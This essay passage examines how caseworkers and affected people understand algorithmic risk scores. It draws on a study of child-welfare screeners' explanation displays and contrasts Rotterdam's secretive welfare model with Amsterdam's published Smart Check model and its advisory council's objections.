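Zytek and colleagues first watched three teams, 19 screeners and supervisors in all, discuss real past cases. The teams had their usual information plus the score, without an explanation. One team said it didn't understand what the score meant well enough to use it accurately. When the score contradicted their own view, teams sometimes ignored it and sometimes guessed at its cause. Although the model's developers could read it, the teams still wanted to know how the model had produced the score.

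The researchers then built a set of displays and tested them with 13 of the staff, using real case descriptions and invented data. In 92% of 73 case reviews, the screeners found it helpful to see how much each factor had contributed to that case's score. They never chose the page that showed which factors mattered most to the model in general. This is further evidence that people handling a case want reasons for that case and have little use for an explanation of the whole model.

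Even true statements about the model confused the screeners. The model used the child's age both as a number and as a series of yes-or-no age bands, so age could seem to count heavily on one line and hardly at all on another. Screeners found it harder to understand that "child has siblings" was "false" than that the child had no siblings. One screener saw that missing birth dates for two parents had lowered a score, and could not see how that protected a child. The researchers merged the overlapping lines, reworded the negative ones and showed only ten factors unless the screener asked for more.

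Zytek concludes that explanations that are accurate about the world may be more useful to screeners than explanations that are faithful to the model. This conflicts with Rudin's case for interpretable models, which rests on faithfulness. Explanations of the first kind may suit a team with ten minutes per case, but the family has a different interest. If missing birth dates affect the score, leaving them out of the display because they look odd would hide a factor that someone might want to correct.

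The screeners' own judgement also limits what an explanation of the score can tell a family. Screeners reported relying on the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in about 16% of their reviews, compared with 46% for participants with no experience of child welfare. Their most common reason for trusting the model was that its score agreed with their intuition. In most cases, then, a family that asked why the department was investigating would learn more from how the screeners interpreted the report than from the model's 461 weights.

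Some screeners used the display to find gaps, and a few trusted the model less because they saw that it had not taken into account a key fact, such as that a case was really one for the police. A number alone could not have shown them this. The study recorded what staff found helpful, but not whether they made better decisions. The researchers count referred children and families among the people affected, but they designed and tested the displays for staff.

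### Secrecy and the choice of model

Reporters at Lighthouse Reports were surprised when Amsterdam released its documents at once, because they had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere. Rotterdam, for example, used a black-box model with more than 60 characteristics to choose which welfare recipients to re-investigate. Lighthouse writes that few of the people under investigation realised that an automated system had scored them.

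The models alone do not explain the difference between the two cities, because a city can publish or withhold a model whether or not it is interpretable. Amsterdam chose an interpretable model and was also willing to publish it, probably because it wanted to avoid another scandal. The two systems may have looked much the same to people under investigation. In both cities an official asked them for more documents, and it did not help them that somebody else could read Amsterdam's model.

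A simpler model helps an authority that has to answer questions. Meuwese and colleagues cite a judge's observation that public bodies in court struggle even to state which data they used or how an algorithm reached its result. An official could explain both for a model that adds up 15 inputs, but with 461 inputs, the explanation of the result would be long. Using fewer inputs would not require the authority to tell people that a model had scored them, or distinguish the model's influence from the staff's.

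### The people who did receive usable reasons

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee that advised the city on welfare, is the clearest case of affected people receiving reasons they could use. It had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and their representatives. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the Smart Check team met the council at the end of 2021, gave a detailed presentation on the model's purpose, its data and variables, the analysis of bias and the effect on the staff's work, and then answered questions.

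The members objected that the model treated year of birth as a sign of risk, which they considered discriminatory. The city removed age and some other variables before the pilot. The readable list of inputs let people without technical training spot something they thought unfair and get it changed, as advocates of such lists hope. But they needed only the list, which a city could also provide for a black-box model.

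In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the council thought it disproportionate to run everyone's data through an algorithm. Listing the model's inputs could not resolve this larger objection. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" one member, Anke van der Vliet, told the reporters whose account the Pulitzer Center published. The members understood enough about the model to reject it, but their advice was not binding, and the city went ahead with the pilot a year later.
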